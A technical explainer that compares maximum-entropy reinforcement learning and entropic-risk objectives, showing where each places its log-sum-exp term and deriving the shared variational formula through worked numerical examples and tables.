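# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and entropic risk: two objectives that are often confused

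## What does each objective ask an agent to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a sequence of decisions, learns from numerical rewards how to act. The standard goal is to maximize the average total reward. Two families of methods with similar names change that goal. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* (MaxEnt RL) adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. *Entropic-risk* methods replace the average with a quantity that also depends on how widely the total reward varies. Both lead to formulas containing the logarithm of a sum or average of exponentials, which is one reason writers sometimes attribute one family's results to the other.

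### The common setting

Both objectives use the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions. At each step, the agent is in a *state* s, picks an *action* a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ according to *transition* probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The total reward over one episode is the *return*. It can vary because the environment may respond differently to the same action and because the policy may choose actions at random.

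The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is what the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value V(s) is what it can expect from the state before it has chosen. In standard reinforcement learning the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

Here E is an average over the possible next states. A rule that computes a state's value from the values one step later is called a *backup*. An agent that follows this backup is *risk-neutral*, meaning it values a sure return of 5 the same as a coin flip between 0 and 10. Many papers also multiply V(s′) by a discount factor slightly below 1 to keep endless sums finite. The formulas below omit this factor except where it makes a difference.

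### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The entropy of a policy in a state is H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the MaxEnt objective as the expected sum, over all the steps of an episode, of

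r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

where the *temperature* α is a positive number that sets how much a nat of entropy is worth in units of reward. The backup that goes with this objective is

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

and the best policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), so that better actions are exponentially more probable but no action has probability zero. V is now the *soft value*. It is easy to check that the formulas fit together. Under this policy −α log π(a|s) equals V(s) − Q(s,a), so the Q-value of any action plus its share of the entropy bonus comes to exactly V(s). That no other policy does better follows from a duality between entropy and the log-sum-exp function.

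In a state with two actions, whose Q-values are 1 and 0, and at a temperature α of 1, the soft value is log(e + 1), or about 1.31. The agent takes the better action 73% of the time, which gives an average Q-value of 0.73, and the entropy of its choice adds the remaining 0.58. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time, and the soft value is 1.00 to two decimals. At a temperature of 10, the split is close to even, 52% to 48%, and the soft value is 7.44, nearly all of it entropy bonus. Because it includes this bonus, a soft value is not a forecast of reward. With n actions, it lies between the best Q-value and the best Q-value plus α log n, and it falls to the best Q-value as α goes to zero.

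The Q-value half of the backup takes a plain average over next states, as in the standard Bellman equation. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already derived a recursion with this structure, with a soft maximum over actions and an ordinary expectation over states, while working on a different problem, inferring a person's goals from observed behaviour. They measured *causal entropy*, the uncertainty about each action given only the states seen so far. An agent in an uncertain environment cannot condition its choice on states that have yet to occur, and the plain average over next states follows from this restriction.

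Because the entropy bonus applies at every visited state, the agent has a reason to seek states where it can act more randomly later. Haarnoja and colleagues distinguish this from adding noise to each choice separately. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the effect is large. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and the temperature is 1. From the starting state, negative actions lead to a "good" state and the rest to a "bad" one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximises expected return goes to the good state and earns 1. A MaxEnt agent can spread its choice over an interval of width 2 in the bad state, but only 0.2 in the good one. The difference in entropy is log 10, about 2.3 nats, which outweighs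 the reward difference of 2. Ignoring a small discount, the MaxEnt-optimal policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time. Nothing in this environment is random, so the result does not depend on the agent's attitude to risk.

Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic are two well-known algorithms for computing a MaxEnt policy, and neither introduces a new objective. Soft Q-learning, from the same 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues, trains a neural network to satisfy the soft backup. When the actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum over actions becomes an integral and it is hard to draw actions from the resulting policy, so a second network learns to produce approximate samples. Soft actor-critic alternates between estimating the soft Q-values of the current policy and moving that policy closer to the exponential of those Q-values, within a manageable class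 such as Gaussian distributions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proves that an idealised version, with finitely many actions, converges to the best MaxEnt policy in the class. The policy update minimises a KL divergence, a measure of difference between distributions, but only to fit the policy to its target. It does not penalise the policy for moving away from an earlier one.

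### Staying close to a reference policy

That idea is *KL-regularised* reinforcement learning. The designer fixes a reference policy π0, for example a language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the agent pays for departing from it. The price in each state is α times the KL divergence

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s))

which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π uses an action that π0 never takes. The backup keeps its form, except that an average under the reference policy replaces the sum over actions:

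V(s) = α log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

The best policy is proportional to π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), which is the reference policy reweighted towards actions with high Q-values. The larger α is, the closer the agent stays to π0 and the less it pursues reward. The solution for a single decision without states also appears in relative entropy policy search, an older robot-learning method that limits how far the policy may move in one update. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, write it as the old distribution times an exponential of the return, with the same log-average as the normalising term.

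MaxEnt RL is almost the special case in which the reference policy is uniform. If state s offers n(s) actions and π0 gives each of them probability 1/n(s), the factor 1/n(s) comes out of the sum and the backup becomes

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α) − α log n(s)

The same term appears in the objective itself, since the KL divergence from a uniform policy equals log n(s) − H(π(·|s)). The two objectives therefore differ by α log n(s) for every state the agent visits. If every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same number of steps, the total difference is a constant, so both objectives have the same best policy. In a discounted problem that never ends, having the same number of actions in every state is enough.

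MaxEnt and a KL penalty with a uniform reference can lead to different behavior when the number of actions varies between states or when episode length varies. Suppose an agent with α = 1 must enter one of two rooms. The first offers 2 actions, the second offers 10, and all rewards are zero. Under MaxEnt, the rooms have soft values of log 2 and log 10, so the agent picks the second room five times out of six. Under the KL penalty, both rooms have a value of zero, so the agent picks each half of the time. Similarly, an additional step with n equally good actions and no reward is worth α log n to the MaxEnt agent but nothing to the KL-penalized agent.

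### The entropic certainty equivalent

Entropic risk comes from the economics of gambles. An agent with *exponential utility* values a return x at (exp(θx) − 1)/θ, where the *risk parameter* θ can have either sign. Faced with an uncertain return G, it can ask which sure amount would have the same expected utility. The answer is the entropic certainty equivalent:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θG)]

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, explain the certainty equivalent as the amount of money with the same utility as entering the bet. If θ is negative, the certainty equivalent is at most the mean, and the agent is risk-averse. If θ is positive, the certainty equivalent is at least the mean, and the agent is risk-seeking. As θ approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean.

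For small θ, expanding the logarithm gives

mean + (θ/2) × variance

plus terms that involve the skewness and finer features of the distribution. For a normally distributed return these further terms vanish and the formula is exact. Take a coin flip between 0 and 2, which has mean 1 and variance 1. At θ = −0.1 both the exact value and the approximation are 0.95. At θ = −1 the exact value is 0.57 and the approximation 0.50. At θ = −5 the exact value is 0.14, whereas the approximation gives −1.5, a figure below the worst possible outcome. "Mean minus a variance penalty" is thus a fair description of mild risk aversion only. As θ becomes very negative, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst possible return.

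The corresponding backup is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))] }

An agent can compute the entropic certainty equivalent of the total return one step at a time because the exponential of a sum is a product. The factor exp(θr) for the current reward therefore separates from the factor for later rewards. With discounting, this no longer works with a fixed θ, because the discount factor γ multiplies the later return inside the exponential. The effective risk parameter shrinks from θ to θγ after one step and to θγ² after two. Researchers then have to choose between applying the certainty equivalent once to the discounted total and applying it at each step with a fixed θ. Bahrami and colleagues apply it at each step and note that the two versions are not directly comparable.

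This backup takes an ordinary maximum over actions. A deterministic policy is good enough, because randomising between two actions cannot yield a higher certainty equivalent than the better of them. If the agent does randomise, the variation it causes counts in the same way as variation from the environment. Nass and colleagues found that, in a one-dimensional test problem, risk-averse updates always reduced the random variation that the learning algorithm relies on for exploration. MaxEnt RL rewards the agent for that kind of variation.

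### Where the exponential sits

A backup combines values over the actions the agent might take and over the states that might follow. The objectives differ in which of these two steps uses an exponential.

| Objective | Over the agent's actions | Over the next states | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | maximum | plain average | can be deterministic |
| MaxEnt RL | α log Σₐ exp(Q/α) | plain average | proportional to exp(Q/α) |
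| KL-regularised RL | α log of the π0-average of exp(Q/α) | plain average | proportional to π0 exp(Q/α) |
| Entropic risk | maximum | (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))] | can be deterministic |

In a deterministic environment, the entropic-risk backup reduces to the standard one for every θ, while a MaxEnt agent still randomises. In a stochastic environment with only one available action in each state, the MaxEnt backup reduces to the standard one, because a policy without alternatives has no entropy. The soft value of a gamble is then its mean at every temperature, whereas the entropic-risk value also depends on its spread.

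The word "soft" can refer to different backups, which a reader can tell apart by checking where the expectation is placed. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) first derives a backup that takes a soft maximum over next states as well as actions, notes that this produces risk-seeking behaviour, and then modifies the derivation to recover the plain average over next states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same observation about exact inference in random environments.

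### Symbols, signs and names

Throughout, rewards are quantities to maximise, α is the weight on policy entropy or on KL divergence from a reference policy, and θ is the risk parameter. The two parameters have different units. The temperature α is measured in reward per nat, and θ in inverse reward. If all rewards double, keeping the agent's behaviour the same requires doubling α in the maximum-entropy objective and halving θ in the entropic-risk objective. In their 2018 soft actor-critic paper, Haarnoja and colleagues use the relationship between α and reward scale to omit α and scale the rewards by 1/α instead.

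Notation varies across the literature. Work on fine-tuning language models commonly writes β for the weight on the KL penalty, while Bahrami and colleagues use β for the risk parameter. Their β is positive for risk aversion, so it equals −θ, and they remark that there is no consensus on the sign. Nass and colleagues use γ with the same sign as that β, although γ is also the standard symbol for the discount factor. The economics survey writes the temperature as τ. An agent that minimises (1/λ) log E[exp(λC)], where the cost C is minus the return, is risk-averse when λ is positive, which corresponds to a negative θ. Finance texts often report the certainty equivalent with its sign reversed, as the capital needed to make a position acceptable, so a larger number means a worse position.

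The two objectives got their shared vocabulary from separate sources. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied the exponential criterion as "certain equivalent reward" with "constant risk sensitivity", and their abstract does not mention entropy. The label "entropic" comes from a later theory of financial risk. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the convex risk measures central to that theory to proposals made between 2000 and 2002. They describe these measures as taking the worst case over alternative probability models, with a penalty on the less plausible ones. For the exponential criterion, the penalty is relative entropy, also called KL divergence, and *Minimal Entropy and Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives this as the source of the name. MaxEnt RL is named after a principle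 of statistical modelling, set out by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, of choosing the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what is known. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the principle to decisions such as drivers' choices of route in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extended it to settings where information arrives over time and described the resulting algorithms as "relaxations of the Bellman equation". Ziebart had used maximum entropy mainly to predict what people would do, but by 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues were using the term for an objective for training robots.

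## Does a maximum-entropy agent avoid risky outcomes?

A MaxEnt agent is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking. Between two options with the same average payoff, a risk-averse agent takes the one whose payoff varies less, while a MaxEnt agent is indifferent to that variation. However, a MaxEnt agent favours situations that offer many actions, which can make it look cautious in one environment and reckless in another.

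### Why the spread of outcomes makes no difference

A policy's score under MaxEnt is its expected return plus an entropy term. Suppose an episode ends with a payoff of 10, and the designer replaces it with a coin flip between 0 and 20. Every policy's expected return stays the same, and so does its entropy term, which depends only on how the policy chooses actions and which states it visits. The policy that was best before the change is therefore still best after it. The same holds for a coin flip between −1,000,000 and 1,000,020, which also averages 10.

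The MaxEnt backup also doesn't penalize risk, because it takes a plain average over next states. For an entropic-risk agent with a negative θ, one very bad outcome can dominate the average. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that exponential utility depends on all moments of the return distribution, including variance and skewness. The MaxEnt objective depends only on the first moment, the mean.

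This argument applies to chance that the agent can no longer respond to. If the agent sees the result of a coin flip and then has another decision to make, spread can be worth having. Suppose it can look at a draw of 3 or −1 and then either accept it or take 1 instead. A risk-neutral agent values this opportunity at 2, because it keeps the 3 and swaps the −1 for a 1. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 values it at 2.13, including the entropy bonus. Even a risk-averse agent with θ = −1 values it at 1.57, which is more than a sure 1. All three agents gain because they can react to the draw, whatever their attitude to risk. (These figures, and those in the worked examples that follow, are direct calculations from the formulas in the previous section, not published results.)

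### One safe action and one gamble

In a simple example, an agent makes a single choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean reward is also 1.

For a MaxEnt agent with α = 1, both actions have a Q-value of 1, so it picks each with probability 1/2. It would do the same at any other temperature, or if the risky action gave a reward of 101 or −99 with equal probability.

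For an entropic-risk agent with θ = −1, the certainty equivalent of the risky action is

−log((e⁻³ + e¹)/2) = −0.325

which is well below 1, so the agent always plays safe. With θ = +1 the certainty equivalent is 2.325, and the agent always gambles. A much milder aversion leads to the same choice: at θ = −0.01 the gamble is worth 0.98, still less than 1. The size of θ matters when the gamble has a higher mean than the safe action, because it then determines how much extra mean the agent needs before it accepts the risk. Nass and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated portfolio of 30 assets, in which the assets with higher average returns were also the more volatile. As they increased risk aversion from θ = −0.1 to θ = −10, the returns of the chosen portfolio became less variable and their mean fell.

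A KL-regularised agent copies its reference policy in this example, because the Q-values are equal and the agent would gain nothing by departing from the reference. If the reference gambles 90% of the time, the agent does too, at every α. A cautious reference would produce a cautious agent, but only because the designer chose that reference.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) separates the two effects with an objective that has two KL penalties, each with its own weight. One measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy, and the other measures how far the transition probabilities of an imagined environment depart from the true ones. If the imagined environment has to match the real one, only the policy penalty remains, and a uniform reference policy then gives MaxEnt control. If it can differ, the agent becomes risk-sensitive,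 planning for unfavourable transitions if it is risk-averse and for favourable ones if it is risk-seeking. In the example above, the agent with θ = −1 acts as though the payoff of −1 had a probability of about 98%, whereas a MaxEnt agent uses the true probability of 50%.

Researchers who want an agent to have both properties therefore add a second parameter. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence*, combine an entropy term on the policy with an entropic certainty equivalent over next states. Their method reduces to ordinary MaxEnt control as the risk parameter goes to zero. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls the standard algorithm "risk-neutral SAC". It replaces the expected return with the entropic risk measure and keeps the entropy bonus for a different purpose, to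 control how much the agent explores.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) makes the word "soft" more ambiguous by calling entropic certainty equivalents of future rewards "soft-value functions", although they include no entropy bonus. By that definition, the gamble's soft value is −0.325 at θ = −1, whereas its soft Q-value in the MaxEnt sense is 1.

### The bonus for having more actions

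In a modified version of the example, an agent that chooses the risky action must then press one of eight buttons that all do the same thing before it receives its payoff. If it chooses the safe action, it has only one button to press. The payoffs and their probabilities are unchanged.

The eight buttons give a MaxEnt agent an entropy bonus, as the larger room did in the earlier two-room example. The bonus is α log 8. With α = 1, it raises the Q-value of the risky action from 1 to 3.08, and the agent gambles with probability 8/9. Lowering the temperature leaves the odds at eight to one, because the bonus shrinks in proportion to α but the policy depends on Q/α. If the eight buttons followed the safe action instead, the agent would play safe with probability 8/9.

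| Agent | Chance of gambling, one button after each action | Chance of gambling, eight buttons after the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return only | indifferent | indifferent |
| MaxEnt, any α | 50% | 89% |
| KL-regularised, reference gambles 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Entropic risk, θ = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Entropic risk, θ = +1 | 100% | 100% |

*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) derives the general rule. If one route offers n equivalent follow-up actions and another offers only one, and the rewards are equal, a MaxEnt agent takes the second route with probability 1/(n + 1). The paper also shows how the entropy bonus can interfere with a task. In its example, an agent moves from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner and loses 1 for every step, and each additional dimension of the grid gives it two more actions. At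 a temperature of 0.4, the expected time to reach the goal becomes very large once the grid has more than six dimensions, because the agent has so many ways to move that the entropy bonus it gains by wandering exceeds the reward it loses.

To fix this, they divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, so that the largest possible bonus is the same in every state that has more than one action. This stops the bonus from growing with n but does not remove it. In their example, the route without alternatives now has probability 1/3 for every n. In the eight-button example, the agent would gamble two thirds of the time. A KL penalty with a uniform reference removes the bonus completely, as it did for the two rooms.

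Duplicate actions cause the same problem within a single state. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) describe a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. An agent that maximises the entropy of its actions goes there two thirds of the time. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, which would make the two possible next states equally likely.

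That change could make the agent favour chance itself. In the original example, with one button after each action, suppose that winning and losing lead to different states, so the next state can be safe, won or lost. The policy that spreads its visits most evenly gambles two thirds of the time and reaches each state with probability 1/3. The agent would favour the gamble because it has two possible results, although the size of the stakes would still make no difference. Baram and colleagues split next-state entropy into the randomness of the environment and a term that measures how redundant the actions are. They consider the environment's randomness attractive for exploration but undesirable for control, and base their methods on the redundancy term.

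There is no general limit on how much the entropy bonus can reduce return. Zhang and colleagues take any decision problem with continuous actions and insert extra states, each with one set of actions that continue the original task and another that end it. By adjusting the sizes of these sets and the final rewards, they can make the MaxEnt-optimal policy earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing the best achievable return. Because the loss comes from the objective, longer training or better exploration would not fix it.

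The same bonus can also make an agent appear careful. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, each of which passes through a state with four actions. On open ground, all four actions earn a reward of 1. On a ledge, three earn 1 and the fourth is a fall with a reward of −100. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between the routes because it would never choose to fall. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 gives the ledge a soft value of 1 + log 3 and open ground a soft value of 1 + log 4, so it takes the open route 57% of the time. This tendency is useful in some environments, but it has little to do with how bad the fall is. If the reward for falling were −1,000,000, the probability would still be 57%, because the ledge would still have just one fewer usable action. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bonus can also have the opposite effect. Once a vehicle or drone is beyond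 recovery, every action leads to a similarly poor result, so the agent can act at random without further loss, and the entropy bonus makes such states more attractive than their rewards justify.

### Can the entropy bonus make the worst outcomes worse?

A MaxEnt policy gives every action some probability, so it can create risk even when the environment has none. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives −10. With α = 1, the agent takes the worse action about once in 60,000 choices. With α = 5, it does so about 10% of the time, even if it knows both rewards exactly.

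Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the damage from this kind of randomisation has no upper limit. They measure it with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Their theorem holds for every temperature, every such fraction and every gap M, however large. For each combination there is a decision problem in which the policy that maximises expected return has a CVaR higher by M than the policy that also maximises entropy. It applies to policy entropy and also to the entropy of the states an agent visits, which is the paper's main subject. (The theorem as worded gives a gap of exactly M, while the proof takes M to be positive and establishes a gap of at least M. The formula that introduces CVaR averages the best outcomes, but the proof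 uses the worst.)

The proof uses a problem similar to the safe and risky actions above. The safe branch has a fixed return. The risky branch leads to either a terrible payoff or a good one, and its mean is ε lower than the safe return. An agent that maximises expected return always takes the safe branch. An entropy-regularised agent takes the risky branch nearly half the time if ε is small enough, because the two expected returns are then almost equal. Ashlag and colleagues then lower the terrible payoff until the regularised agent's CVaR is below −M, and raise the good payoff to keep the mean the same. They choose the probabilities so that the good payoff lies outside the worst fraction of returns that CVaR averages and cannot offset the loss.

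In one example, the safe branch has a return of 1, and the risky branch has a return of −1,000 with probability 2% and 21.42 otherwise, for a mean of 0.99. An agent that maximises expected return always takes the safe branch, so the average of its worst 5% of outcomes is 1. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 takes the risky branch 49.8% of the time, which lowers that average to about −198.

The theorem shows that an entropy bonus is not guaranteed to protect an agent from bad outcomes. It does not show that the bonus usually does harm, because the result depends on the safe branch having a slightly higher mean. If the good payoff in the last example is 21.44 instead of 21.42, the risky branch has the higher mean, 1.01, and the agent that maximises expected return always takes it. The average of that agent's worst 5% of outcomes is then about −387, compared with about −200 for the MaxEnt agent. With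 suitable probabilities and a low enough bad payoff, the improvement from the entropy bonus can also be arbitrarily large.

The original safe and risky actions show the same reversal on a smaller scale. The table shifts both risky payoffs down or up by 0.1, so their mean is just below or above the safe payoff of 1. "Worst half" is the average of the worst 50% of outcomes.

| Risky payoffs | Expected return only | MaxEnt, α = 1 | Entropic risk, θ = −1 |
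|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 or −1.1 | never gambles; worst half 1 | gambles 47.5% of the time; worst half about 0 | never gambles; worst half 1 |
| 3.1 or −0.9 | always gambles; worst half −0.9 | gambles 52.5% of the time; worst half about 0 | never gambles; worst half 1 |

The MaxEnt agent chooses almost evenly between the actions in both rows, whichever has the higher mean return. Its bad outcomes are therefore worse than those of an agent that maximises expected return in the first row, and better in the second. The risk-averse agent chooses the safe action in both rows. In the second row, this lowers its mean return from 1.1 to 1 but avoids the chance of losing 0.9. The MaxEnt agent's mean return in that row is 1.05, because it gives up 0.05 for higher entropy.

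## Why does the same log-sum-exp formula appear in both?

The soft value and the entropic certainty equivalent share a formula because both are the optimal score in the same optimisation problem. A player chooses a probability distribution to raise or lower an average, with a KL penalty for departing from a reference distribution. The optimal score is a constant times the logarithm of an average of exponentials. In policy regularisation, the player is the agent and the distribution is over its own actions. In entropic risk, the player is imaginary and the distribution is over chance outcomes, whose real probabilities stay the same.

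### The variational formula

Let X be a random payoff with distribution P, and let M be any other distribution over the same payoffs. (Many texts write Q for M, but Q already stands for Q-values here.) If θ is positive,

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θX)] = max over M of { E_M[X] − (1/θ) KL(M‖P) }

If θ is negative, the maximum becomes a minimum and the penalty is added:

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θX)] = min over M of { E_M[X] + (1/|θ|) KL(M‖P) }

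In both cases the optimal distribution is

M\*(x) = P(x) exp(θx) / E_P[exp(θX)]

which shifts probability towards high payoffs when θ is positive and towards low payoffs when θ is negative.

The proof takes a few lines. The definition of M\* gives log M\*(x) = log P(x) + θx − log E_P[exp(θX)]. Subtracting this from log M(x) and averaging under M yields

KL(M‖M\*) = KL(M‖P) − θ E_M[X] + log E_P[exp(θX)]

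and dividing by θ and rearranging yields

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θX)] = E_M[X] − (1/θ) KL(M‖P) + (1/θ) KL(M‖M\*)

The left side does not depend on M. A KL divergence is never negative, and KL(M‖M\*) is zero only when M equals M\*. The first two terms on the right therefore add up to at most the left side if θ is positive, and at least the left side if θ is negative, with equality only at M\*.

*Information on trajectories* (2026) gives this identity in a more general form, in which P can be any finite set of positive weights, even if they do not add up to 1. This version also covers MaxEnt RL. If each of n actions has a weight of 1, the term −KL(M‖P) becomes the entropy of M, and the formula reads

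α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = max over π of { Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)) }

This is the duality behind the soft backup.

For the formula to hold, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) requires the average of the exponential to be finite, and for M\* to attain the optimum, it requires a slightly stronger condition. Both conditions hold when payoffs are bounded. The formula is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan, who published on it in 1975, but *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Josiah Willard Gibbs's principle from statistical physics.

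### Who chooses the distribution?

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one with a guaranteed reward of 3 and the other with a guaranteed reward of −1. Its reference policy picks each action half the time, and α is 1. The value of this choice is log((e³ + e⁻¹)/2), or 2.325, which is also the certainty equivalent, at θ = 1, of the earlier gamble that pays 3 or −1 on a coin flip. The optimal distribution is also the same in both problems. It puts 98.2% of the probability on the payoff of 3, which gives an average of 2.93, and the KL penalty subtracts 0.60.

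However, the first agent actually takes the better action 98.2% of the time and earns 2.93 on average, while the gambler wins half the time and earns 1 on average. For the gambler, 98.2% is the probability of winning with a hypothetical coin, and the value of 2.325 only expresses how much it likes the bet.

At θ = −1 the imaginary coin favours the loss to the same degree. The average is then −0.93, and the penalty adds back 0.60, which gives the certainty equivalent of −0.325 found earlier. People often describe this as a game. A risk-averse agent plans against an imaginary opponent who can alter the odds but incurs a penalty of 1/|θ| per nat, so the penalty rate is lower when the agent is more risk-averse. A risk-seeking agent plans with an imaginary ally who incurs the same penalty.

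Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, make this imaginary player part of a learning algorithm. They train one set of neural networks to model the real environment and another to model an altered version of it. The altered version shifts towards better or worse rewards and next states, depending on the sign of the risk parameter, with a KL penalty for differing from the model of the real environment. The policy then learns from experience generated by the altered version. Their risk parameter has units of reward and corresponds to 1/θ, so the objective approaches risk-neutrality as the parameter's magnitude goes to infinity.

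One example offers three options: a certain reward of 1, an even chance of 0 or 4, and a 10% chance of 10 with 0 otherwise. The second option has the highest mean, 2. At θ = 0.3, the ally raises the imagined chance of winning 10 from 10% to 69%, which makes the third option worth 3.56, more than the second at 2.57. At θ = −1, the opponent cuts the imagined chance of winning 4 from 50% to 1.8%. The second option is now worth 0.68, so the agent takes the certain reward of 1.

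Granados and colleagues describe MaxEnt RL as removing the ability to modify the environment in this way. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) gives an adversarial reading of KL-regularised choice, but its adversary changes the agent's payoffs and leaves the odds of chance events unchanged.

### Why variance across actions is worth having

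The earlier mean-and-variance approximation of the certainty equivalent carries over to actions, with 1/α in place of θ and averages taken under the reference policy. When α is large compared with the differences between Q-values,

V(s) ≈ (mean of Q under π0) + (1/2α) × (variance of Q under π0)

MaxEnt RL uses a uniform π0 and adds α log n. Taken out of context, the approximation looks like a risk-seeking agent's valuation because it increases with variance.

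The variance bonus arises because the agent can choose its actions. If m is the mean of Q under the reference policy π0, the best policy is approximately π0(a|s) × (1 + (Q(s,a) − m)/α), so it takes above-average actions more often than π0 does. This raises the average Q-value by the variance of Q under π0 divided by α. The KL penalty offsets half of this gain, and the remaining half is the variance term in the formula.

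With rewards of 3 and −1 and a temperature of 10, the reference policy has an average reward of 1 and a variance of 4. The approximation gives a value of 1 + 4/20 = 1.2, and the exact value is 1.199. The agent takes the better action 59.9% of the time, which raises its average reward to 1.39, and the penalty subtracts about 0.20. The agent benefits from variance between actions because it can choose the better one more often. If a fair coin flip determined the reward instead, the agent could not raise its average above 1.

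This variance is across the Q-values of different actions. In MaxEnt RL, each Q-value is already an average over random outcomes, so the spread of a single action's outcomes adds nothing to the variance.

### Opposite ends of one scale

Both formulas contain an exponent, which is 1/α for actions and θ for chance outcomes. The table compares what happens at the extremes.

| Exponent | Over actions (1/α) | Over chance outcomes (θ) |
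|---|---|---|
| +∞ | α → 0: the agent takes the best action | the agent values a gamble at its best possible outcome |
| 0 | α → ∞: the agent follows the reference policy | the agent values a gamble at its mean |
| −∞ | no counterpart, because α is positive | the agent values a gamble at its worst possible outcome |

Standard reinforcement learning has no regularisation, which corresponds to an infinite exponent for actions, and no risk preference, which corresponds to an exponent of zero for random outcomes.

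*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses this scale to describe whole decision trees, assigning an exponent to each branching point. An exponent of plus infinity marks a decision by the agent, zero marks a chance event and minus infinity marks a move by a perfect opponent. The same framework therefore covers games such as backgammon, which mix all three. Ortega and Braun suggest that the exponent reflects how much control the agent has over the variable. This fits the comparison here because an agent has full control over its actions in standard reinforcement learning and none over the weather.

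They also suggest that the same parameter can measure computational effort or express an attitude to risk. For computational effort, they compare the optimal distribution with the result of drawing several options at random and keeping the best. They prove that the two become exponentially close as the exponent, which is also the number of draws, increases. We can infer little from this about small exponents, because both distributions concentrate on the best option as the exponent grows. The control reading is useful when the exponent applies to actions, where a high value means that the agent is good at getting what it wants. The risk reading is useful when the exponent applies to chance outcomes, where a high value means that the agent plans as though favorable outcomes were more likely than they are.

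### Two penalties with separate weights

Both choices appear in the two-penalty objective of Bhole and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They work with costs, a positive weight λᴾ for the policy and a signed weight λˢ for the transitions. In terms of rewards, α = 1/λᴾ and θ = λˢ. The agent chooses a policy π to maximise, and an imaginary player chooses transition probabilities τ to maximise (if θ is positive) or minimise (if θ is negative), the expected sum over all steps of

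r(s,a) − α log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) − (1/θ) log(τ(s′|s,a)/p(s′|s,a))

Here p denotes the true transition probabilities, and the expectation is over actions drawn from π and next states drawn from τ. Taking this expectation turns the two logarithms into KL divergences. The number of steps is finite, and α and θ are constant.

Solving this problem takes two applications of the variational formula per step, working backwards from the end of the episode. Once the values V(s′) are known, the imaginary player has to pick a distribution over next states for each state and action. The formula with P = p and exponent θ gives

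Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))]

where the expectation uses the true probabilities. The agent then has to pick a distribution over actions. The formula with P = π0 and exponent 1/α gives

V(s) = α log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The best policy has the same form as in KL-regularised RL, and the imagined transition probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s,a) exp(θV(s′)). When θ equals 1/α, the averages over actions and next states scale values by the same factor inside the exponential, so they combine into a single average.

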